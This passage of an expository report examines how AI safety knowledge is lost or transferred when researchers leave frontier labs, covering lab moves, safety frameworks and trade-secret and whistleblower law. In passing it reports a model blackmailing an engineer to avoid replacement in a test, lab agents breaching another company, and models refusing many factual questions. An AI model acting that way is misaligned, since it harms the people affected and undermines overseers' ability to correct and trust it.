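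Ambulance work is a better comparison for AI safety than chip design because mistakes can kill people. But paramedics repeat broadly similar tasks, and a new paramedic can learn them from experienced colleagues. If only one engineer has tried a particular repair to a safety filter, no colleague can pass on that knowledge after the engineer leaves.

Forgetting can also undo a company's improvements. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality-improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and found that forgetting affected the gains in quality. *Organizational Memory Loss*, by 20forty, describes a 2025 study of government IT projects at 94 US agencies, which found that staff turnover significantly disrupted outcomes.

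Economists still debate how much organizations forget. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, some believe forgetting substantially affects both individual companies and the wider economy. It also gives the example of a company that forgets because production slows during a recession, which can happen even if nobody resigns. An AI lab could lose safety knowledge in the same way if it moved its testers to other work for a year.

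These studies measure performance, quality and project outcomes rather than accidents, so they make Kletz's argument more plausible but don't test it directly. A company that does its work less well could easily end up hurting someone, but how often a lost lesson leads to an accident is still unclear.

Losing several people together may be worse than losing them one at a time. Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite earlier research finding that Dutch accounting firms were more likely to fail after losing staff, particularly when people left in groups for a firm nearby. This is partly because departing accountants take clients with them, which safety researchers do not. But a group is also more likely to include everyone who knew a particular thing.

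### Whether acquired staff stay

An acquisition normally gives the buyer both a startup's files and its staff, but this helps only if the staff stay long enough to explain the files. New employees of all kinds often leave, so *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024) compared acquired workers with regular hires, using US Census Bureau data from 1990 to 2011. The data included 3,700 startup acquisitions, 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires, as Kim explained in Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*.

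In *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, Somers reports that 33 percent of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12 percent of regular hires with similar skills and experience. Kim gave a somewhat smaller gap in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, saying acquired workers were twice as likely to leave as regular hires with nearly identical profiles.

*Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) attributes the gap to a lack of choice. A regular hire chooses to join a company, but most of a startup's employees have no say in whether it is sold, and some end up at a company they would never have applied to.

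These rates make it risky to depend on one person for safety knowledge. If only one acquired engineer understands why a filter fails in long conversations, the buyer has about a one-in-three chance of losing that understanding within a year. If two engineers understand it and decide independently whether to stay, the chance of losing both is about one in nine. The real risk is probably higher because colleagues often leave together.

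The knowledge may also end up with a competitor. Kim gives the example of Hybritech, a biotechnology company that the drug maker Eli Lilly acquired. Amylin, IDEC and Nanogen, which had their roots in Hybritech, became direct competitors of Lilly.

Kim's explanation suggests that people who join through a license-and-hire deal should stay longer than acquired workers, because they choose to accept the job. Shazeer chose to return to Google but left in less than two years. One famous researcher with offers from several rivals is weak evidence about how long others will stay, though companies make these deals to hire people like him.

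### How well the findings fit AI safety

Patents record things that work, but much safety knowledge is about things that failed or reasons not to release a product. If a recruit persuades her new employer to abandon a feature that had gone badly at her old one, she has successfully transferred knowledge, but a researcher counting patent citations would miss it. Trade-secret law may also leave her less free to describe a failed experiment than a published invention.

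For this reason, the figures of 202 percent and 25 percent are weak evidence of how much safety knowledge moves. The real amounts could be larger, because much of this knowledge leaves no record, or smaller, because companies hire people to build products and may not want to hear reasons against building them.

The finding that knowledge stays close to the recruit probably applies to AI labs, because it depends on how much time people have and whom they work with, and neither is specific to patents. The damage from turnover probably applies too, and could be worse at an AI lab where a single person has done the relevant work. The finding that knowledge flows back to the old employer is the least likely to apply, since companies try to keep safety failures private.

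Research on AI workers, such as Li and colleagues' study of employment records, has not yet shown whether researchers who change labs bring safety knowledge with them. A better test could borrow Singh and Agrawal's design. Researchers could list the safety tests that people published at one lab before leaving, check whether the labs that hired them began using those tests, and compare those labs with labs that hired someone else. Labs often describe their safety tests when they release a model, so some of the data is already public.

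This would still miss the failures that nobody published. To trace those, researchers would need internal reports, messages and accounts from people who were there. Outsiders rarely get such material except in a lawsuit, and even then they may get only a redacted copy, as in Garcia's case.

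## Safety researchers who move between frontier labs

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish some of their safety research, so when a safety researcher changes labs, outsiders can check which projects reappear at the new lab and which continue at the old one. They can't see what the labs keep private, but they can still learn more about such a move than the public knows about what Shazeer and De Freitas brought back to Google.

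### The founding of Anthropic

Anthropic has presented itself as the more safety-minded lab since its founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The founders included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI; Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety and policy; and Chris Olah, who had led work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

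Olah took his interpretability project with him when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. At OpenAI, his team had traced small groups of connected neurons in image-recognition models, and in December 2021 Anthropic published a similar analysis of small language models. OpenAI's next widely noticed interpretability result came in May 2023, when it used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in the much older GPT-2.

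Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, continued at both labs. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in January 2022, and Anthropic published its own version that April. The method makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer, so both companies had a commercial reason to keep working on it. These two projects suggest, though only weakly, that safety work is more likely to continue after the people who started it leave if it also improves the product.

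### The end of Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, and Jan Leike led the team.

The team's best-known experiment, which it called weak-to-strong generalization, dealt with the problem that people may one day have to supervise models that know more than they do. The researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. A model at about the level of GPT-2 labeled the answers to a set of questions, and the team trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of GPT-4's ability survived the bad teaching:

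share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is GPT-4 trained on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is GPT-4 trained on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. With a modified training method, the student performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was much better than its supervisor but worse than the ceiling.

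Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded their team, moved its members to other groups and put another cofounder, John Schulman, in charge of alignment research, the work on making models do what people intend. Schulman left for Anthropic that August.

Leike was already at Anthropic, working on the same problems. In 2025 he and Collin Burns, lead author on the weak-to-strong paper, helped write an Anthropic paper on drawing out what a model knows without human labels. This is one of the clearest examples in the public literature of a research project continuing at a new lab after its researchers moved there.

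OpenAI lost a team with its own goal and a promised share of computing power. The loss of computing power may have been smaller than it sounds, because the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that the team had never received the promised amount. OpenAI continued other alignment research, and in June 2024 it published work on training a model to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Such a model also has an obvious use in a product.

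### Moves in 2025 and 2026

Andrea Vallone's move is the most closely related to the subject of the Character.AI lawsuits. She led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users who show signs of mental distress or become too attached to it. In October 2025 the company reported consulting more than 170 mental health experts and reducing unwanted replies in such conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Wired reported the next month that she was leaving and that her team would report to Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In January 2026 she joined Anthropic to work under Leike.

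Heidecke then left too, in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that he joined OpenAI in 2021 and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. His work included the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. After he left, Saachi Jain became interim head, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded to cover both research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead.

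Within about eight months, OpenAI's work on distressed users lost both its leader and the person who took over her team. OpenAI still has the published results and presumably the tests, but any unwritten negative know-how may have left with the two leaders. The new structure could help if it makes researchers consider safety earlier. But Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and objections that might slow it down, and a safety team that disagrees with her has one fewer independent manager to appeal to.

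Some people have moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked at Anthropic, would be OpenAI's head of preparedness, the job of anticipating severe risks from its models. But more of the publicly known moves have been to Anthropic. Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI staff had gone there by July.

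### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

Other safety researchers leave without joining a rival. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other in February 2026. Two resignations that autumn attracted far more attention.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had spent three years at the two companies but only four months at Anthropic. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors,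 but he worried about what competitive pressure would do later.

Anthropic probably lost little safety knowledge when Coxon left. His warning concerned the labs' intentions and the race between them, which senior colleagues already understood. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger believed the company was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, speaking only for himself, agreed that developers believe AI could cause extinction. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two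 are in tension."

OpenAI probably lost more when David Robinson left. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Someone in that job has to ask each team what it tested, what it found and what it would rather leave out. The finished reports are public, but OpenAI can no longer rely on his memory of those discussions.

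Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". If so, few people at OpenAI can remember first-hand why it made a safety decision in 2022, which makes a written record of the reasons more important. Short tenures are partly a result of fast growth, since a company that hires thousands of people will have mostly new staff even if nobody leaves.

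Robinson blamed OpenAI's approach to safety rather than poor record-keeping. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wrote that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and noted that OpenAI's own agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted OpenAI to take the care expected at a nuclear plant. In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), he said that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

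This reply doesn't really answer Robinson, because a company can improve its safeguards after each failure and still have the failures he describes. But releasing a product to find its faults does produce safety knowledge, and some faults may be hard to find otherwise. Robinson's argument is strongest for harms that nobody can undo.

### How written safety frameworks spread

Labs have also adopted one another's practices, including safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a lab might require tighter security and filters before releasing a model that could give a novice real help with making a biological weapon. The first frameworks at four labs had much the same structure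 under different names.

| Lab | First version | Thresholds | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels | Catastrophic misuse; models acting autonomously |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Low, medium, high and critical risk | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels | Autonomy; biosecurity; cyberattacks; AI research |
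| Meta | February 2025 | Moderate, high and critical risk | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |

The timing of the frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI does not suggest that departing staff carried the idea between the two labs, because the frameworks did not appear soon after the relevant people moved. The best-known moves had been from OpenAI to Anthropic, but Anthropic published first and OpenAI followed three months later. Scandinaro arrived at OpenAI more than two years after OpenAI published its first framework. Aleksander Madry, who led the team that wrote that framework, had come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

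People may have mattered more at the beginning. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, an outside testing group now called METR, for helping with its framework. Beth Barnes, who led the group, had worked at OpenAI. She helped shape a practice that OpenAI later adopted, but did so publicly and from outside the labs.

Publication and political pressure explain the later spread better. In October 2023, before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. OpenAI announced the same week that it was writing what became its framework. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next one, due in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon released theirs in the weeks around the Paris deadline, and xAI released a draft.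 Hiring safety researchers from other labs is unlikely to explain why so many companies published close to a summit.

Law has since made safety frameworks harder to abandon. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. But it does not guarantee that the framework will be strict. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it can't control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks.

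Even so, a company might well have to hire someone to apply a safety framework. Anyone can copy a threshold for biological weapons from a rival's website, but deciding whether a particular model has crossed it takes judgment about which tests to trust.

### Sharing findings without moving

Labs also publish system cards, reports released with a model that describe its safety tests and known faults. In May 2025 Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model, playing an office assistant about to be replaced, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. The next month the company ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail. It also released the code, so a rival could run the tests on its own models without hiring anyone from Anthropic.

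A system card contains only what the company chose to include, so it is a poor way to learn about faults the company missed. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to find such faults by running their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better in most of these tests. When OpenAI tested whether models made up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers. Each lab thus learned something about its own models without anyone having to change employers. However, tests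 that a lab designed around its own models may be unfair to a rival's.

The exchange depended on goodwill between competitors. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a suspected breach of its terms, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. An exception like this is easy to withdraw if it rests only on a company's promise.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, provides a more permanent arrangement. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could cover a new way to get past a chatbot's safeguards, which every lab needs to know about quickly. The members keep what they share confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how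 often this sharing has prevented harm. The agreement also doesn't obviously cover a user slowly becoming dependent on a well-behaved chatbot.

Antitrust law limits such cooperation because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Telling a rival about a security flaw is fairly safe legally, but agreeing with the rival to delay a product is much riskier, even if both companies think the product is dangerous. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, names this risk as one obstacle to joint restraint by the labs.

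Several lab chiefs called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Later in September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The plaintiffs will need to show more than public support for the same policy, which is not in itself an agreement. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any joint safety plan that affects release dates.

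### Whether safety researchers should leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded staff to quit the frontier labs. He argues that safety work at the labs is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to release. If he is right, a talented safety researcher may mainly be helping a company release stronger models sooner.

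Bengio also doubts that people inside the labs can judge this well. He writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved. A researcher who tells herself that she does more good by staying may be doing the same, and a large salary could make her less objective. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safe.

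Bengio adds that researchers who leave have somewhere else to work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He is recruiting for his own organization, so he isn't a neutral adviser, but having an alternative employer makes leaving less of a sacrifice.

Those who favor staying can cite Bengio's concession that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, made a version of this case in his 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*. He imagined a careless company in a hurry, with perhaps ten employees who take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. They couldn't make the company slow down, but they might persuade it to adopt cheap safeguards, such as monitoring its own AI agents. If all ten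 resigned on principle, nobody would be left to set up the safeguards or notice when they failed. The loss would be worst at the least careful lab, where a conscientious person would also most want to leave.

Some people have joined a lab for similar reasons. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a charitable funder, where he had studied the risks of AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Decisions about a model's character are hard to influence from outside the lab.

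Bengio would probably answer that a few easy safeguards could do harm if they make a reckless project look responsible. Robinson's experience gives this some support. He was close to the launches and wrote the official account of their safety, but still concluded that the company gave people too little opportunity to be careful.

Insiders have had some effect, though. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated incidents involving their models. The pause was limited, since OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28. Leaving can have an effect too. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and he might have attracted less attention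 if he had still worked at Anthropic.

Joe Benton took a third course, leaving Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. He thinks the public will not support restraint while it can't see what happens inside the labs. The move lets him use some of his experience without working for a company he has to judge. But he will learn less about Anthropic's newest systems than he did as an employee unless the company gives METR access.

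Whether a researcher should stay or leave depends mostly on what she can do in her job. A pretraining researcher like Coxon gives up little influence over safety by leaving, and stops contributing to the race he objects to. Someone who can delay a launch, or who alone understands why a safeguard fails, has a much stronger reason to stay. That reason mostly disappears if managers always overrule her, and she might do more good at METR or LawZero. Before she goes, she can limit the loss of safety knowledge by writing down the failed repairs and the objections her managers rejected, and leaving the notes where her successor will find them.

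## What a departing researcher may lawfully take or tell

A researcher who leaves her notes behind still remembers what she wrote in them. She may legally use some of that knowledge in her next job, but not all of it. Other rules apply if she wants to warn a government official or the public. Many of the leading American labs are in California, so that state's law greatly affects what safety researchers can pass on.

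### General skill and trade secrets

An employee may use her general skill and experience wherever she works, even if she gained them at her old employer's expense. A tester who has spent three years attacking chatbots has learned to write a convincing fake user and to tell a real fault from a fluke. She may use both skills for a rival as soon as she resigns.

A departing researcher may not use her old employer's trade secrets. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. California's statute has a similar definition. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, such as theft, or by disclosing or using it despite a duty to keep it confidential.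 Working out the same thing independently is lawful. Courts generally protect secrets an employee remembers as well as those on her laptop, though a download is much easier to prove.

Much safety knowledge can meet the definition of a trade secret. Most states, including California, base their trade secret statutes on a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Its drafters noted that long and expensive research proving that a process does not work could be very valuable to a competitor. The finding that a repair to a safety filter failed fits this description, because a rival that hears about it can skip months of work.

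An unpublished weakness is less certain to count as a trade secret. Information about it has the kind of value a trade secret needs if a rival could use it to find the same fault in its own filter, but a court may doubt that it qualifies if its only use is to embarrass the company. Confidentiality agreements usually cover more than trade secrets, though, so a researcher who reveals the weakness could still be breaking a contract.

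### Why confidentiality terms matter more in California

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after she leaves. California has treated most of these agreements as void since 1872, and a law that took effect in 2024 applies this rule even to agreements signed in other states. The main exception is for people who sell a business. A founder who sells her startup may have to stay out of the market for a while, although her engineers can join a rival the next day.

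A California lab usually can't stop a safety researcher from joining a competitor, so it has to rely on the confidentiality agreement she signed. Some employers have tried to use confidentiality to block such moves. In many states, a company can argue that a former employee could hardly do her new job without using its secrets. California rejects this theory, called inevitable disclosure. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, traces the rejection to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), where the court reasoned that the theory would turn employment agreements into non-competes. In 2020 another California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively kept a man from working in his field.

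These rules help safety knowledge spread by letting the people who have it change jobs. But each researcher has to judge for herself which parts of what she knows are her own skill and which are her old employer's secrets. She may be sued for saying too much, and the law rarely punishes silence, so a cautious researcher may keep quiet about the failures her new colleagues most need to hear about.

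### A tester who knows that a filter fails

Ines, the fictional tester who moved from Alder to Birch, found that Alder's chatbot stops directing suicidal users to help in very long conversations. Suppose she also knows that the safety filter starts to fail after about 300 messages, and that Alder tried two fixes, one of which made the chatbot respond coldly to people in distress.

She can tell Birch to test very long conversations. Any good tester might recommend this, and the general problem is public, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. She shouldn't hand over Alder's test scripts, the figure of 300 messages or the details of the failed repairs.

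Ines's position is harder if a Birch engineer proposes the same repair that made Alder's chatbot cold. Explaining what happened at Alder would probably disclose a trade secret, but if she says nothing, Birch may release a chatbot that hurts people. Her best option is to insist that Birch test every repair on simulated users in distress, which is good practice regardless of what she knows. Birch will then discover the problem itself, though it will have to repeat Alder's work. Alder's lawyers might argue that she used the secret to choose the test, but they would struggle to prove it if she asks for the same test every time. Birch could also ask Alder for permission, because the owner of a secret is free to share it.

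Ines can say more to a government official. The U.S. Code protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This immunity applies whether or not she still works at Alder. But she needs to suspect a violation, and a weak filter is not always illegal. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing their products from encouraging suicide. If that law covers Alder's chatbot and managers ignored her finding, she probably has something to report. A lawyer could help her decide, and the immunity covers that conversation too.

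Courts have applied the immunity. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 case in which a dismissed manager had given company secrets to her lawyer during a discrimination suit. Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* explains that the immunity can also protect someone whose employer sues only under state law. But the immunity covers trade-secret claims, and the statute does not mention breach of contract, so Alder might still sue Ines over her confidentiality agreement. Courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime, but a faulty filter may not be a crime. The immunity also wouldn't excuse her for breaking into Alder's server to fetch her old report.

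It doesn't cover telling a journalist or posting online either. Ines can say publicly that long conversations with chatbots are risky, or that she left because she thinks Alder cares too little about safety, much as some researchers did when they resigned in 2026. But if she publishes the 300-message figure, Alder could sue her even if the warning saves lives. She may include a trade secret in a court filing, but only under seal, which keeps it from the public.

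### xAI v. OpenAI

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over trade secrets that several employees allegedly took when they left xAI for OpenAI. The reported claims concern source code and training methods rather than safety findings, but the same law applies to both.

According to xAI, eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. Tishler writes that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly took source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers. In August xAI sued Li, who denies wrongdoing. The court temporarily barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew his job offer. On September 24, xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in the Northern District of California.

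Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit on February 24, 2026. She found that xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. xAI alleged that several employees had left at about the same time, talked to the same recruiter on the encrypted app Signal and downloaded files while negotiating their offers. Lin did not think this was enough to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged a theft, and xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received the files. As Tishler points out, xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI, because Li never started the job at OpenAI and so could not have used xAI's secrets there.

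Lin let xAI revise its complaint but refused to pause the case for six months while the company looked for more evidence. She thought xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Tishler expected xAI to need something like a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential files, a job offer that depended on delivering them, or signs of the secrets in OpenAI's systems.

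The revised complaint focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed it on June 15, this time without allowing another attempt. She said that companies routinely ask candidates about earlier projects, and that ruling for xAI could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026), xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under the federal act.

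On July 13 xAI gave notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The same day, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal fees. Both matters were pending in mid-July. To win the fees, OpenAI must show that xAI sued in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that xAI was wrong. OpenAI argues that xAI's real aim was to discourage employees from joining a rival, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Whether or not that is true, an engineer who saw xAI sue Li might well hesitate to change companies.

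Apple has since sued OpenAI, on July 10, making the kind of allegation that xAI's complaint lacked. Apple claims that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, directed Apple staff who were interviewing at OpenAI to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions. If Apple can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it received information passively.

If Lin's rulings survive the appeal, a lab should not be liable merely for asking a candidate how she has tested chatbots. The candidate gets no such protection for her answer. The lab also has to be careful with what it hears, because knowingly using another company's secret can be misappropriation even if the lab didn't ask for it.

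Proving that a lab used a secret may be hard. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Beck Reed Riden asks how a company could show that a particular stolen file or method shaped anything inside a frontier model. Negative know-how would probably be even harder to trace, because using it often means not doing something. A rival that skips a failed repair leaves no code for an expert to compare. Some lessons about failed safeguards may therefore spread despite the law, but a researcher who wants to act lawfully can't rely on that.

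### OpenAI's exit agreements

Some employers ask for further promises when people leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

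A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticize. It can bar someone from criticizing a company even when the criticism rests entirely on public facts, whereas a confidentiality term covers only information the company has kept private. If Ines had signed a non-disparagement term, she would have given up the right to say most of what she could otherwise lawfully say about Alder in public.

OpenAI backed down within days. Altman said he was embarrassed by the equity provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not do so, and released them from their non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. The former employees still had a duty to protect OpenAI's confidential information.

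In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The next month, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged people from going to regulators.

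### Who has whistleblower protection now

Legislators have since filled part of this gap. The table compares the main laws and one bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law or bill | People covered | Former employees | Concerns that count | Who may receive a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trade-secret immunity | Any individual | Yes | Suspected violations of law | Officials and lawyers, in confidence |
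| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Not mentioned | Catastrophic risks; violations of the act's safety rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Yes | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | Employers and authorities; the public in some cases |
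| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors | Yes | Violations of federal law; serious dangers to safety, health or national security | Federal officials, Congress and managers |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting these concerns, or from using contracts that prevent such reports. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and many startups never train a model that large.

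The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide does not meet this definition, and one that encourages the suicides of sixty teenagers in separate conversations probably wouldn't either, because those would be separate incidents.

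A warning about the harms alleged against Character.AI would not count as a report of catastrophic risk under SB 53. An employee who gave such a warning would have to rely mainly on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law to officials or managers. SB 53 leaves that protection in place.

It is unclear whether SB 53 protects former employees. The act defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not mention people who have left. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A former employee could reasonably argue that the ban on restrictive contracts still protects her because she signed her confidentiality agreement while she was a covered employee,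 but the text does not confirm this.

Employees who do qualify get strong protection. If a lab fires a tester after she reports a danger, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This process is close to the alarm channel that Stafford Beer thought organizations needed, and it makes a warning more likely to remain in the company's records after the person who raised it has left.

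Devin Kim, an engineer, says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety. He alleges that his supervisor had rejected his calls for safeguards on Grok, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so he probably has to rely on older California law for his claims of retaliation and wrongful discharge. No court had ruled on those claims when the article appeared in June.

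European Union law gives whistleblowers broader protection. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and consumer protection, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. She can also be protected for disclosing trade secrets if she had good reason to think this was necessary to reveal the breach. In Europe, Ines might have a lawful way to tell a newspaper about the 300 messages. But the directive works through the national laws of member states, so it will probably offer little protection to someone whose job and contract are in San Francisco.

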